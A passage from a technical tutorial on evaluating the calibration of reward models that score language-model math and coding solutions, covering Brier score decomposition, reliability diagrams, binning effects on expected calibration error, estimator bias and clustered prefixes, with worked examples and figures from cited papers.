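Whether an error counts as reliability or grouping loss can depend on the test set. Suppose a PRM gives 0.8 to every prefix, and the success probability is 0.9 on easy problems and 0.3 on hard ones. On the hard problems alone, the squared error of 0.25 is entirely reliability, and replacing 0.8 with 0.3 would remove it. On an equal mix, the average success probability is 0.6, reliability is 0.04 and grouping loss is 0.09, so rescaling cannot remove most of the error. This helps to explain why the standard rescaling methods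 that Park and colleagues fitted on MATH problems typically failed on the AIME. Reliability must be at least the square of the ECE, because the average of squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. For R1-Qwen-7B on the AIME, reliability is therefore at least 0.508² = 0.258, or 62% of the raw Brier score of 0.414. Rescaling fitted on AIME results could have removed that part.

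### Counting only overestimates

An overestimate of success can be more harmful than an underestimate, for example if it leads a system to stop sampling too early. Park and colleagues therefore also report a positive Brier score, the mean of max(s − K/N, 0)², which counts underestimates as zero. On MATH500, overestimates made up 71% to 92% of the raw PRM's Brier score, depending on the language model.

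A perfect score also has a positive Brier score above zero, because K/N is sometimes lower than p by chance. At p = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates contribute equally to the squared error, so the expected positive Brier score is 0.125 with one rollout and 0.016 with eight. At p = 0.9, the noise looks mostly like overconfidence. With one rollout, a perfect score of 0.9 is too high by 0.9 in the 10% of cases that fail and too low by 0.1 in the rest. The expected positive Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, out of a total of 0.090. With eight rollouts, it is 0.007 out of 0.011. An evaluator who finds that most of a model's squared error comes from overestimates should check how much of it noise could explain. In Park and colleagues' raw results, noise is too small to explain the pattern.

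The correction for the ordinary Brier score doesn't work here, and no exact correction exists. The average of any quantity computed from K is a polynomial in p, but the target, max(s − p, 0)², is zero for every p above s and positive below it, which no polynomial can be. The only general solution is to run more rollouts. A simpler alternative is to report the average of s − K/N, which is unbiased, next to the corrected Brier score.

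A model can also get a perfect positive Brier score by giving everything a score of 0, so the measure should be reported with the ordinary Brier score. Qiao and colleagues combine several reward predictions and give more weight to the lower ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, this reduced the positive Brier score from 0.195 for a standard PRM to 0.148. The ordinary Brier score fell less, from 0.209 to 0.173. The difference between the two scores is the part due to underestimates, which rose from 0.015 to 0.026. The method was better overall, but an increase in underestimates offset some of the reduction in overestimates.

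### Comparison with a constant prediction

A low Brier score may only mean that the outcomes were easy to predict. If 1% of solutions are correct, a constant score of 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.0099 without reading any of them. The Brier skill score takes this into account:

skill = 1 − B/uncertainty = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model does no better than the base rate. The model in the example with 200 solutions has a skill score of 1 − 0.22/0.24 ≈ 0.08. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses the skill score to show the trade-off between the two parts of the Brier score.

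Skill is negative when reliability is larger than resolution. Siegert (2013) gives an example with six equally common event probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.10. The forecaster gives the correct probability for the lowest five but forecasts 1 when the probability is 0.55. That one mistake makes reliability 0.034, larger than the resolution of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 0.30 does better. Most reward models produce many scores near 1, so the same kind of error could easily cancel out their ability elsewhere.

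Park and colleagues report that, on AIME prefixes from Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning lowered the PRM's Brier score from 0.194 to 0.0029. Nearly all of this improvement came from learning that the language model almost never succeeds. It solves only 0.42% of the problems with a single sample. Always predicting 0.0042 would give a Brier score of at most 0.0042 × 0.9958 = 0.0042, because a target between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m). The fine-tuned PRM's skill relative to this constant is therefore at most about 0.31. It would be negative if no prefix had more than one success in eight, because the constant's Brier score would then be at most about 0.0005.

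The same calculation for all six language models gives:

| Model | AIME solved | Highest possible Brier score of a constant | Raw PRM | Fine-tuned PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.026 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.081 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.072 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
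| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.121 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

The raw PRM is far worse than a constant for every model. After fine-tuning, it still seems worse for Llama-3.1-8B and perhaps for R1-Llama-8B. For the other four models, the constant's actual score could be above or below the PRM's. These comparisons are approximate because the solve rates are averaged over questions and the Brier scores over prefixes. Publishing the variance of K/N over the prefixes would allow an exact comparison, because that variance is the best constant's Brier score. The fine-tuned PRM is also at a slight disadvantage because its scores are predicted medians, while the mean minimises the expected Brier score.

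This comparison is arguably unfair to the fine-tuned PRM, because the constant uses the AIME success rate and the PRM was trained only on MATH problems. Siegert's note on Murphy's decomposition recommends comparing a forecast with whatever people would use without it. Someone who knew only that Llama-3.1-8B solves 47% of MATH500 might use 0.47 for every AIME prefix, and would get a Brier score of at least 0.19. The PRM's score of 0.041 is much better. The PRM has learned to predict low success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME problems, but its Brier score is not evidence that it can tell which AIME prefixes are more likely to lead to a correct answer.

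## Reliability diagrams and the choice of score bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed success rate against the score to show which scores are too high and which are too low. The Brier score measures the size of a model's errors but does not show their direction. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as one number. Both the diagram and the ECE normally require grouping the scores into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result considerably.

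### From a table of scores to a diagram

Suppose an ORM scores 12 solutions and the checker accepts seven of them:

| Score | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into five bins of equal width gives:

| Score bin | Solutions | Mean score | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of solutions |
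|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.350 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 0.935 | 0.833 | 0.102 | 0.051 |

The diagram has one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The top bin's point lies below the diagonal because its scores are too high on average. The solution that scored 0.35 is alone in its bin and succeeded, so its point is far above the diagonal. A single success is little evidence that the score was wrong, even though the point looks like the worst error in the plot, so a good diagram also shows how many solutions each bin holds.

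Some people plot each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the mean score. Here that would move the top bin's point from 0.935 to 0.9 and shrink its apparent gap from 0.102 to 0.067.

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.192. With n items in total and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |mean score in b − success rate in b|.

For prefixes, the evaluator uses the rollout rate K/N in place of the 0 or 1.

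### Different bins, different errors

Multiplying each bin's averages by its number of items gives an equivalent formula:

ECE = (1/n) Σ_b |Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)|,

where the inner sum covers the items in bin b. Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel, so the ECE depends on which items share a bin. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of scores, while equal-count bins hold equal numbers of items. For the same 12 solutions, they give:

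| Number of bins | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.158 |
| 12 | 0.293 | 0.308 |

Ten equal-width bins give a calibration error of 0.278. Twelve solutions are far too few for a real test, and part of the increase with more bins comes from sampling bias, which shrinks as each bin gains items. But errors in opposite directions also cancel within bins in large samples.

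Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because |x + y| is at most |x| + |y|, where x and y are the summed differences between score and correctness in the two parts. Going from four equal-count bins to six lowers it only because some of the new bins combine solutions that were in different bins before.

For any choice of bins, the ECE is at least the difference between the average score and the overall success rate (here 0.083) and at most the average absolute difference between score and outcome (here 0.308). If nearly all errors have the same sign, these limits are close together and the choice of bins hardly affects the ECE. On AIME prefixes from Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the underestimates, averaged over all prefixes, cannot exceed the success rate. If that rate is about 0.004, as it is for single samples, the limits are at most 0.008 apart, so Park and colleagues would have found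 an ECE close to 0.236 with any bins.

Bin edges matter when scores take only a few values. If a model gives whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 and the diagram has ten equal-width bins, two ratings must share a bin. These are 9 and 10 if each bin includes its lower edge, and 0 and 1 if each includes its upper edge.

Equal-count bins have a different problem with tied scores. Suppose 20 solutions all score 0.9 and 18 are correct. In a single bin the gap is 0. If the software splits them into two bins of ten and both failures fall in the same bin, the success rates are 0.8 and 1.0, and the ECE is 0.1. The order of rows in a file could cause this split, so tied scores should stay in the same bin.

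### Scores that pile up

Reward models often give most items nearly the same score. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to reason about two solutions to the same math or programming problem and rate each from 0 to 10. Before training, the model gave most solutions a 10, and about half of the solutions at each rating were correct. The reliability diagram is therefore a nearly flat line at 0.5, with almost all the solutions at its right-hand end. After training, the ratings were more spread out and the line was much closer to the diagonal.

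Even perfect training would leave these ratings slightly off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues converted each rating v to 0.1 + 0.08v, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and used a cross-entropy formula to compute the reward from that value. If a solution has probability q of being correct, given the information available to the model, the expected reward is highest when 0.1 + 0.08v = q. The best rating is therefore 8.75 at q = 0.8 and 10 at q = 0.9. Dividing these ratings by 10 gives probabilities of 0.875 and 1, which are too high by 0.075 and 0.1. An evaluator could correct this by using 0.1 + 0.08v as the score.

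PRM scores can also cluster. Ma and colleagues applied the sampling-budget formula to raw scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and raised the target probability from 0.5 to 0.999. The average budget hardly changed, which they attribute to nearly all the scores lying in the same narrow range. At a score of 0.99, the formula gives one sample for a target of 0.5 and two for a target of 0.999.

Suppose 1,000 solutions include 100 with scores below 0.1, 50 with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and 850 with scores above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put 85% of the solutions into one bin, so the diagram can't show whether solutions scored 0.99 are correct more often than those scored 0.91. The eight middle bins share 50 solutions, about six each, so their points may vary widely by chance. Ten equal-count bins divide the high scores much more finely, but they put all 50 middle solutions into one bin with 50 of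 the high-scoring ones, so that bin's average is little help in judging a score of 0.5. Drawing the diagram both ways is worthwhile when scores are this concentrated.

### Giving every bin the same weight

Because the ECE weights bins by size, a large error in a sparse bin has little effect on it. Average calibration error (ACE) gives every occupied bin the same weight:

ACE = (1/M) Σ |mean score in b − success rate in b|,

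where M is the number of occupied bins. Qiao and colleagues report it to give errors in different score ranges equal importance. The abbreviation can cause confusion, because ACE also stands for adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-count bins. The manual for a calibration package on CRAN, the main archive of software for the R statistics language, states that its ACE function does not use such bins.

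A few solutions can dominate the ACE. Suppose 995 of 1,000 solutions are in the top bin, with a gap of 0.01. The other five score 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, each in its own bin, and only those scoring 0.45 and 0.65 are correct. Their gaps are 0.25, 0.35, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. The ECE is 0.012, but the ACE is 0.343, almost entirely because of these five solutions. This can happen even with perfect calibration, because a solution alone in its bin with score s and success probability s has an expected gap of 2s(1 − s), which is 0.495 at a score of 0.45.

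The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions, as the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from Park and colleagues show:

| Language model | MATH500 raw, ECE | MATH500 raw, ACE | MATH500 fine-tuned, ECE | MATH500 fine-tuned, ACE | AIME raw, ECE | AIME raw, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.458 |
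| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.401 | 0.394 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.355 | 0.389 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.476 | 0.361 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.113 | 0.508 | 0.368 |

On the AIME, the PRM has its lowest ECE and highest ACE on prefixes from Llama-3.2-1B. This language model almost never succeeds, so the gap in each bin is close to the bin's mean score. If every equal-width bin contains prefixes, those means average about 0.5, close to the reported ACE of 0.492. Any PRM whose scores covered the full range would get roughly the same ACE, however few of its scores were high. The ECE of 0.236 is more informative here because it reflects how often the PRM gives high scores.

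Fine-tuning reduced the ECE on these AIME prefixes to 0.0041, but the ACE was still 0.131. The bins with a gap of at least 0.131 can hold at most about 3% of the prefixes (0.0041/0.131), since otherwise the ECE would be higher.

The match between the raw ECE and ACE on MATH500 is harder to understand. Equal-count bins would explain it, but if the paper used them throughout, the two measures would agree in the other columns too. Equal gaps in every bin, or a single occupied bin, would also produce a match, but neither seems likely for six models. The paper doesn't explain the match, which could be a copying error. Fine-tuning seems to increase the ACE for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, but that result depends on the doubtful raw figures.

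Qiao and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can affect a comparison between PRMs. They tested a standard PRM and BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution over the success probability, on 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of math problems with images, the standard PRM had the lower ECE (0.321 against 0.378), but the ACEs were almost equal (0.285 and 0.282). On MMStar, a broader set of questions about images, the ECEs were almost equal (0.270 and 0.276), but BetaPRM had the lower ACE (0.190 against 0.216). The small differences are well within the variation between training runs, so neither benchmark shows a clear reversal in ranking.

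### Errors that the ECE misses

Suppose a reward model scores 100 solutions at 0.92, all of them correct, and another 100 at 0.98, of which 90 are correct. The scores are 0.08 too low in the first group and 0.08 too high in the second. With ten equal-width bins, all 200 solutions fall into the top bin, where the mean score and the success rate are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.08. Twenty bins is the default in one ECE function in PyHealth, a library for medical machine learning.

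Grouping items by something other than their score, such as problem difficulty, can reveal grouping loss. Narrower score bins can't reveal it, because items with exactly the same score stay in the same bin.

The ECE is also zero for a model that always outputs the base rate of the test set, because all the items fall into one bin whose mean score equals its success rate. Park and colleagues point out that binned measures may unfairly reward this behaviour. If the untrained Qwen3-8B had rated every solution 10 and half were correct, its ECE would have been 0.5. Rating every solution 5 would have reduced the ECE to 0 without making the ratings any better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

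The fine-tuned PRM's ECE of 0.0041 for Llama-3.2-1B on the AIME is no better evidence of skill than its low Brier score, since a model that always output 0 would probably have an ECE of about 0.004. ACE has the same problem, because a constant score occupies only one bin, which makes its ACE equal to its ECE. A constant score appears as a single point on a reliability diagram. Without a diagram, readers can recognize one by its resolution of 0 or AUC of 0.5.

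### Diagrams without fixed bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) proposed reliability diagrams in which the data determine the bins. Their method uses isotonic regression, which fits a success rate that never falls as the score rises. The algorithm puts each item in its own bin, orders the bins by score, and merges neighbouring bins whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher success rate. For the 12 solutions, the fitted success rate is 0 for the two lowest-scoring solutions, 0.5 for the next four, 0.67 for the next three and 1 for the last three.

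The method measures miscalibration, as the reliability term does, by how much the Brier score falls when these rates replace the original scores, here 0.193 − 0.139 = 0.054. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of bins, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same diagram. Park and colleagues instead use isotonic regression to rescale PRM scores.

The drawback is that the method assumes success rates never fall as scores rise. In the example with scores of 0.92 and 0.98, the success rate falls from 1.0 to 0.9, so the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both an estimated success rate of 0.95. The estimated miscalibration is then 0.0039, although the true mean squared gap is 0.08² = 0.0064, and the diagram doesn't show that the higher-scoring group succeeds less often. An ordinary diagram with narrow bins would show this.

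Kernel smoothing avoids bins by estimating the success rate at each score from items with similar scores, usually with more weight on closer ones. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between the score and this estimate. The evaluator must choose a bandwidth, which sets how wide a range of scores each estimate uses. With equal weights, the estimated success rate at a score of 0.93 is 0.50 when the average includes solutions within 0.025 of that score, 0.80 within 0.06, and 0.83 within 0.1.

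Smoothing is also less accurate near 0 and 1, where reward-model scores tend to cluster. The solutions within 0.06 of 0.98 have scores of 0.93, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. Their average is 0.96, below 0.98, because no score can exceed 1. If success rates rise with the score, the estimate at 0.98 will tend to be too low and make the model look overconfident. Edge corrections exist, but the evaluator has to report that choice too.

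### Bin settings in published tests

Recent papers on PRM calibration use different settings:

| Paper | Bins for the ECE | Also reports ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 10 of equal width, from 0 to 1 | yes |
| Ma and colleagues | 12 of equal width, over a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 | no |
| Park and colleagues | number and type not stated | yes |

The wider range keeps predictions at the boundary from being cut off and also moves the bin edges. A score of 0.91 falls in the top bin when ten bins cover 0 to 1, but in the second-highest of these 12. Shum and colleagues also used ten bins for their ORM on software tasks.

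No choice of bins is right for every reward model, so a report should give the number of bins, their edges, the number of items in each and the rule for tied scores. Once the scores and outcomes exist, calculating the ECE with several binning settings takes almost no extra compute. If two models change rank when the number of bins goes from 10 to 20, the ECE alone is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

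## Bias and uncertainty in expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on chance as well as on the choice of bins, and chance tends to raise it. In the last section's example, 12 solutions in five equal-width bins had an ECE of 0.192. A perfectly calibrated ORM with the same 12 scores would have an ECE of 0.194 on average, so the result is not evidence of miscalibration.

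To check this, suppose each solution succeeds with a probability equal to its score. The six scores in the top bin add up to 5.61. All six solutions succeed 66% of the time, and the summed scores then differ from the number of successes by 0.39. Otherwise the difference is at least 0.61. The average difference over all cases is 0.52. The averages for the five bins add up to 2.32, and dividing by 12 gives 0.194.

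### Why noise adds to the ECE

In a calibrated bin, the success rate is sometimes above the mean score and sometimes below it, and these differences average out to zero. But the ECE uses absolute values, so a deviation in either direction counts as error. If the gap is roughly normally distributed around zero with standard error σ, its expected absolute value is

E|gap| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

In a bin of 50 independent prefixes that all have a score and a success probability of 0.5, one rollout per prefix gives σ = √(0.25/50) = 0.071 and an expected gap of 0.056. With eight rollouts per prefix, σ falls to √(0.25/400) = 0.025 and the expected gap falls to 0.020. If the bin holds a single prefix with eight rollouts, averaging |K/8 − 0.5| over the binomial distribution gives an expected gap of 0.137. Computing the ECE separately for each problem makes the bias much worse because each bin then holds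 very few prefixes.

The bias also grows with the number of bins. If a calibrated ORM's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its expected ECE with n solutions and M bins is about 0.31√(M/n), where 0.31 is 0.80 times the average of √(s(1 − s)) over the scores s. For 1,000 solutions, this is 0.031 with ten bins and 0.044 with 20.

A real error in a bin makes the bias smaller, because noise then rarely changes the sign of the gap. For σ = 0.05:

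| True gap | Expected measured gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | less than 0.001 |

The ECE therefore flatters bad models relative to good ones, and it can hide part of the benefit of recalibration.

The bias also depends on the scores. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with one item and one bin. A model that predicts every outcome correctly with a score of 0 or 1 has an ECE of 0. A model that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0.5, although it is also calibrated if half of all items succeed. The paper concludes that comparing two models by raw ECE alone is unjustified. This matters for small differences, but noise can't plausibly explain a difference as large as the one Shum and colleagues found between SWE-RM (0.047) and the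 SWE-Gym verifier (0.283).

### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

A bin's gap is noisy partly because the bin has few prefixes, which may happen to be easier or harder than their scores suggest, and partly because each prefix has few rollouts. For n independent prefixes with N rollouts each, the variance of the average gap is

(Var(p − s) + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / n.

Running more rollouts from the same prefixes reduces only the second term. If the evaluator can afford R rollouts in total, then n = R/N, and the variance becomes

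(N Var(p − s) + E[p(1 − p)]) / R.

The standard error is smallest at N = 1, so the best way to measure pooled calibration is to run one rollout from each of many independent prefixes. The table shows the standard error for 400 rollouts from prefixes that all score 0.5.

| Design | Every prefix has p = 0.5 | Half have p = 0.9, half p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prefixes, 1 rollout each | 0.025 | 0.025 |
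| 200 prefixes, 2 rollouts each | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 50 prefixes, 8 rollouts each | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| 25 prefixes, 16 rollouts each | 0.025 | 0.081 |

The expected gap for 50 prefixes with eight rollouts each is therefore 0.020 only when all the prefixes have the same success probability. In the mixed bin it is 0.047, and unlimited rollouts from the same 50 prefixes would lower it only to 0.045.

The formula assumes that prefixes are independent and that only rollouts cost anything. In practice, a new independent prefix requires a new problem and a new solution. If obtaining one costs as much as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts per prefix is

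N = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p − s)),

rounded to a whole number of at least 1. If the average rollout is 45% as long as a full solution, c is about 2.2. In the mixed bin this gives N = 1.1, so one rollout is still best. If half the prefixes had p = 0.4 and half had p = 0.6, it would give 7.3, because the prefixes would be so similar that sampling more of them would help little.

The original solution can serve as a rollout from its own prefixes without extra sampling, provided the same policy generated it. But the evaluator must then choose where to cut it without using information from later steps. The evaluator can cut every solution after step 5, for example, but not halfway through, because the halfway point depends on the solution's full length, and failed solutions may be longer than successful ones.

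Estimating grouping loss still takes at least two rollouts per prefix, because a single result of 0 or 1 can't separate real variation in p from rollout noise. Training a model to predict this variation also takes at least two. Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM to predict a mean and a concentration, which sets how widely p may vary around the mean. With one rollout per prefix, the probability of the observed result depends only on the mean, so the data would contain no information about the concentration. An evaluator who needs both measurements could run one rollout from every prefix and a second from a random sample of them.

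### Subtracting the bias

Squaring the gap also turns noise into error, but the amount it adds is easier to remove. If the true gap is δ, then

E[gap²] = δ² + σ²

for any δ, so an evaluator can estimate σ² and subtract it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study this estimator, which is Ferro and Fricker's corrected reliability. It subtracts o(1 − o)/(m − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, where o is the bin's success rate and m is its number of items.

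Suppose a bin has 50 prefixes with one rollout each, a mean score of 0.50 and 29 successes. The success rate is 0.58, so the squared gap is 0.0064. Subtracting the correction, 0.58 × 0.42/49 = 0.0050, leaves 0.0014. The square root of that is 0.038, less than half of the measured gap of 0.08.

For rollout rates, or when the scores within a bin differ, the evaluator can divide the sample variance of K/N − s in the bin by the number of prefixes and subtract the result.

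Kumar and colleagues show that the correction also reduces the number of samples needed. Estimating the squared error to within half its true value normally takes a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of bins. With the correction, the number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, because random errors in different bins partly cancel. The proof requires every bin to have at least half of an equal share of the data, so equal-count bins suit it better than equal-width ones. In tests on an image classifier with 100 bins, the corrected estimates were much closer to the full-data value than the uncorrected ones. With ten bins the results were mixed, although the correction avoided very bad estimates.

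The corrected squared error is not comparable with a published ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for the ordinary ECE:

1. Treat each bin's observed success rate as the true one.
2. Draw new success rates from normal distributions around these values, using the standard errors of the bins.
3. Compute the ECE for the simulated rates, and repeat many times.
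4. Subtract the average increase over the observed ECE.

They call this method a heuristic because they have no proof of how well it works, though it clearly improved the estimates in their experiments on image classifiers. For a perfectly calibrated model, it removes only part of the bias. The observed gap in a bin already contains noise with standard error σ, and the simulation adds the same amount of noise, so the simulated gaps have a standard error of √2 σ. Their average size is 1.13σ, compared with 0.80σ for the observed gaps. The method subtracts the difference, 0.33σ, which leaves a bias of 0.47σ. In the bin of 50 prefixes with one rollout each, the expected gap falls from 0.056 to 0.033.

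### Choosing bins to reduce the bias

Using fewer bins reduces noise but hides errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues found this in a recalibrated image classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured both effects by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the scores and success rates of ten image classifiers, then generated realistic artificial data from these curves. Because they knew the true calibration error of this data, they could measure the bias of each estimator directly. The number of bins that gave the lowest bias grew with the sample size.

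Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. They attributed this to skewed scores, which leave the lower equal-width bins almost empty. Many reward models have similarly skewed scores, so the result probably carries over to them, although the study did not test any.

They also propose a way to choose the number of bins. The evaluator starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time, as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next. For the 12 solutions in the earlier example, the procedure stops at four bins, because with five (of three, three, two, two and two solutions) the success rate falls from 1 in the third bin to 0.5 in the fourth.

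In the realistic simulations, the bin-adding method's average absolute bias was 31% lower than that of the corrected squared error with 15 equal-count bins. But for perfectly calibrated models, the corrected squared error had the lower bias. The choice therefore depends on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the model to be. Like isotonic regression, the bin-adding method assumes that success rates never fall as scores rise, so it can hide cases where they do.

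The same simulations suggest how many samples are needed to detect miscalibration. Allowing a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a calibrated model miscalibrated, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a calibration error of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. These errors are root-mean-square gaps, not average absolute gaps, and the samples are independent.

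### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

An evaluator can also ask what ECE a perfect model would get in the same test. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a simulation of this kind to draw consistency bars, which show how far each point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were reliable. Vaicenavicius and colleagues apply it to the ECE. A simple version for reward models is:

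1. Keep the real scores and bins.
2. For each item, draw a success with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise a failure.
3. Compute the ECE from these simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and find the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is the share of simulated errors that are higher than the measured error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a small example with several classes, where the measured error was 0.1787 and about 1.6% of the 1,000 simulated errors were higher. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also resample the scores with replacement before the second step, so that the simulation reflects chance in which items the test set contains.

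When each prefix has several rollouts, simulating K with a binomial distribution with N rollouts and probability s assumes that every prefix has p = s, but calibration requires this only on average. In the mixed bin of 50 prefixes with eight rollouts each, the simulation would give an average gap of 0.020, while the true average gap for a calibrated model is 0.047. The test would therefore reject calibrated PRMs far too often. Using one randomly chosen rollout per prefix avoids this problem because each result is then 1 with probability s for a calibrated model, however much p varies.

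The p-values can be unreliable even with single outcomes. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reviews earlier experiments with ten classes, in which resampling produced p-values that were too small, so the tests rejected calibrated models too often. It recommends no particular fix for binary scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a test for binary outcomes based on the ranking of the scores, and proves that the test's false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level for any sample of at least four.

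With enough data, a test can give a small p-value even when the error is too small to matter. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, their test fairly consistently flagged the versions with the best predictive likelihood as miscalibrated. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the error alongside the p-value. Subtracting the average simulated ECE from the measured ECE can underestimate that size, because the bias shrinks as the true error grows. If every bin had a true gap of 0.10 and σ = 0.05, the measured ECE would be about 0.101, and subtracting the simulated 0.040 would leave only 0.061.

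### Prefixes from the same problem

All the methods above assume independent items, but prefixes from one solution share their early steps, and solutions to one problem share its difficulty. If the PRM overestimates success on a hard problem, it will probably do so for most of that problem's prefixes. A test with 60 AIME problems, eight solutions per problem and an average of 62.5 steps per solution would have 30,000 prefixes but still cover only 60 problems.

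The calculation is the same as for Xin's groups of eight answers. The denominator there was the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prefixes per problem and ρ is the correlation between the errors K/N − s of two prefixes from the same problem. Dividing the number of prefixes by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 60 problems with 500 prefixes each:

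| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 589 |
| 0.3 | 150.7 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 250.5 | 120 |

The effective number of prefixes cannot exceed the number of problems divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.3, ten prefixes per problem are equivalent to 162 independent prefixes in total, and testing 50 times as many raises the effective number by only 23%. If problems have different numbers of prefixes, m should be the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. For example, if half the problems have 200 prefixes and the other half have 800, m is 680 rather than the average of 500.

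For the raw PRM on AIME prefixes from R1-Qwen-7B, the average gap is close to the ECE of 0.508 that Park and colleagues reported. Subtracting the square of this gap from the Brier score of 0.414 gives an error variance of about 0.414 − 0.508² = 0.156. If the 30,000 prefixes were independent, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.002. With 60 problems and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between errors on the same problem, the standard error is 0.028, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.055. Even if every prefix of a problem had the same error, the standard error would be only 0.051. The finding that the PRM is badly overconfident here is therefore safe, although the ECE is not precise to three decimal places.

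Smaller calibration errors are harder to interpret. Shum and colleagues measured SWE-RM's ECE of 0.047 on 16,000 attempts at 500 problems. If the attempts were independent and the scores evenly spread, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.008 with ten bins. If the correlation ρ between attempts at the same problem were 0.5 and all 32 attempts at each problem fell in the same bin, the design effect would be 16.5, and the perfectly calibrated model's ECE would be about 0.032. Its actual ECE would probably lie between these two values, since attempts at one problem may fall in several bins.

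Clustering also affects how many rollouts are worth running. Suppose a test has 500 problems, 80 prefixes per problem and eight rollouts per prefix, 320,000 rollouts in all. Let the variance of p − s be 0.08 between problems and another 0.08 between prefixes of the same problem, and let p(1 − p) average 0.09. The variance of the average gap is then

0.08/500 + 0.08/40,000 + 0.09/320,000,

which gives a standard error of 0.0127. With one rollout per prefix it would be 0.0128. Seven-eighths of the rollouts add almost nothing to the estimate of pooled calibration, though they do help with training and with estimating grouping loss. Testing 1,000 problems with one rollout per prefix would lower the standard error to 0.0091 with a quarter of the rollouts.

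### Bootstrapping over problems

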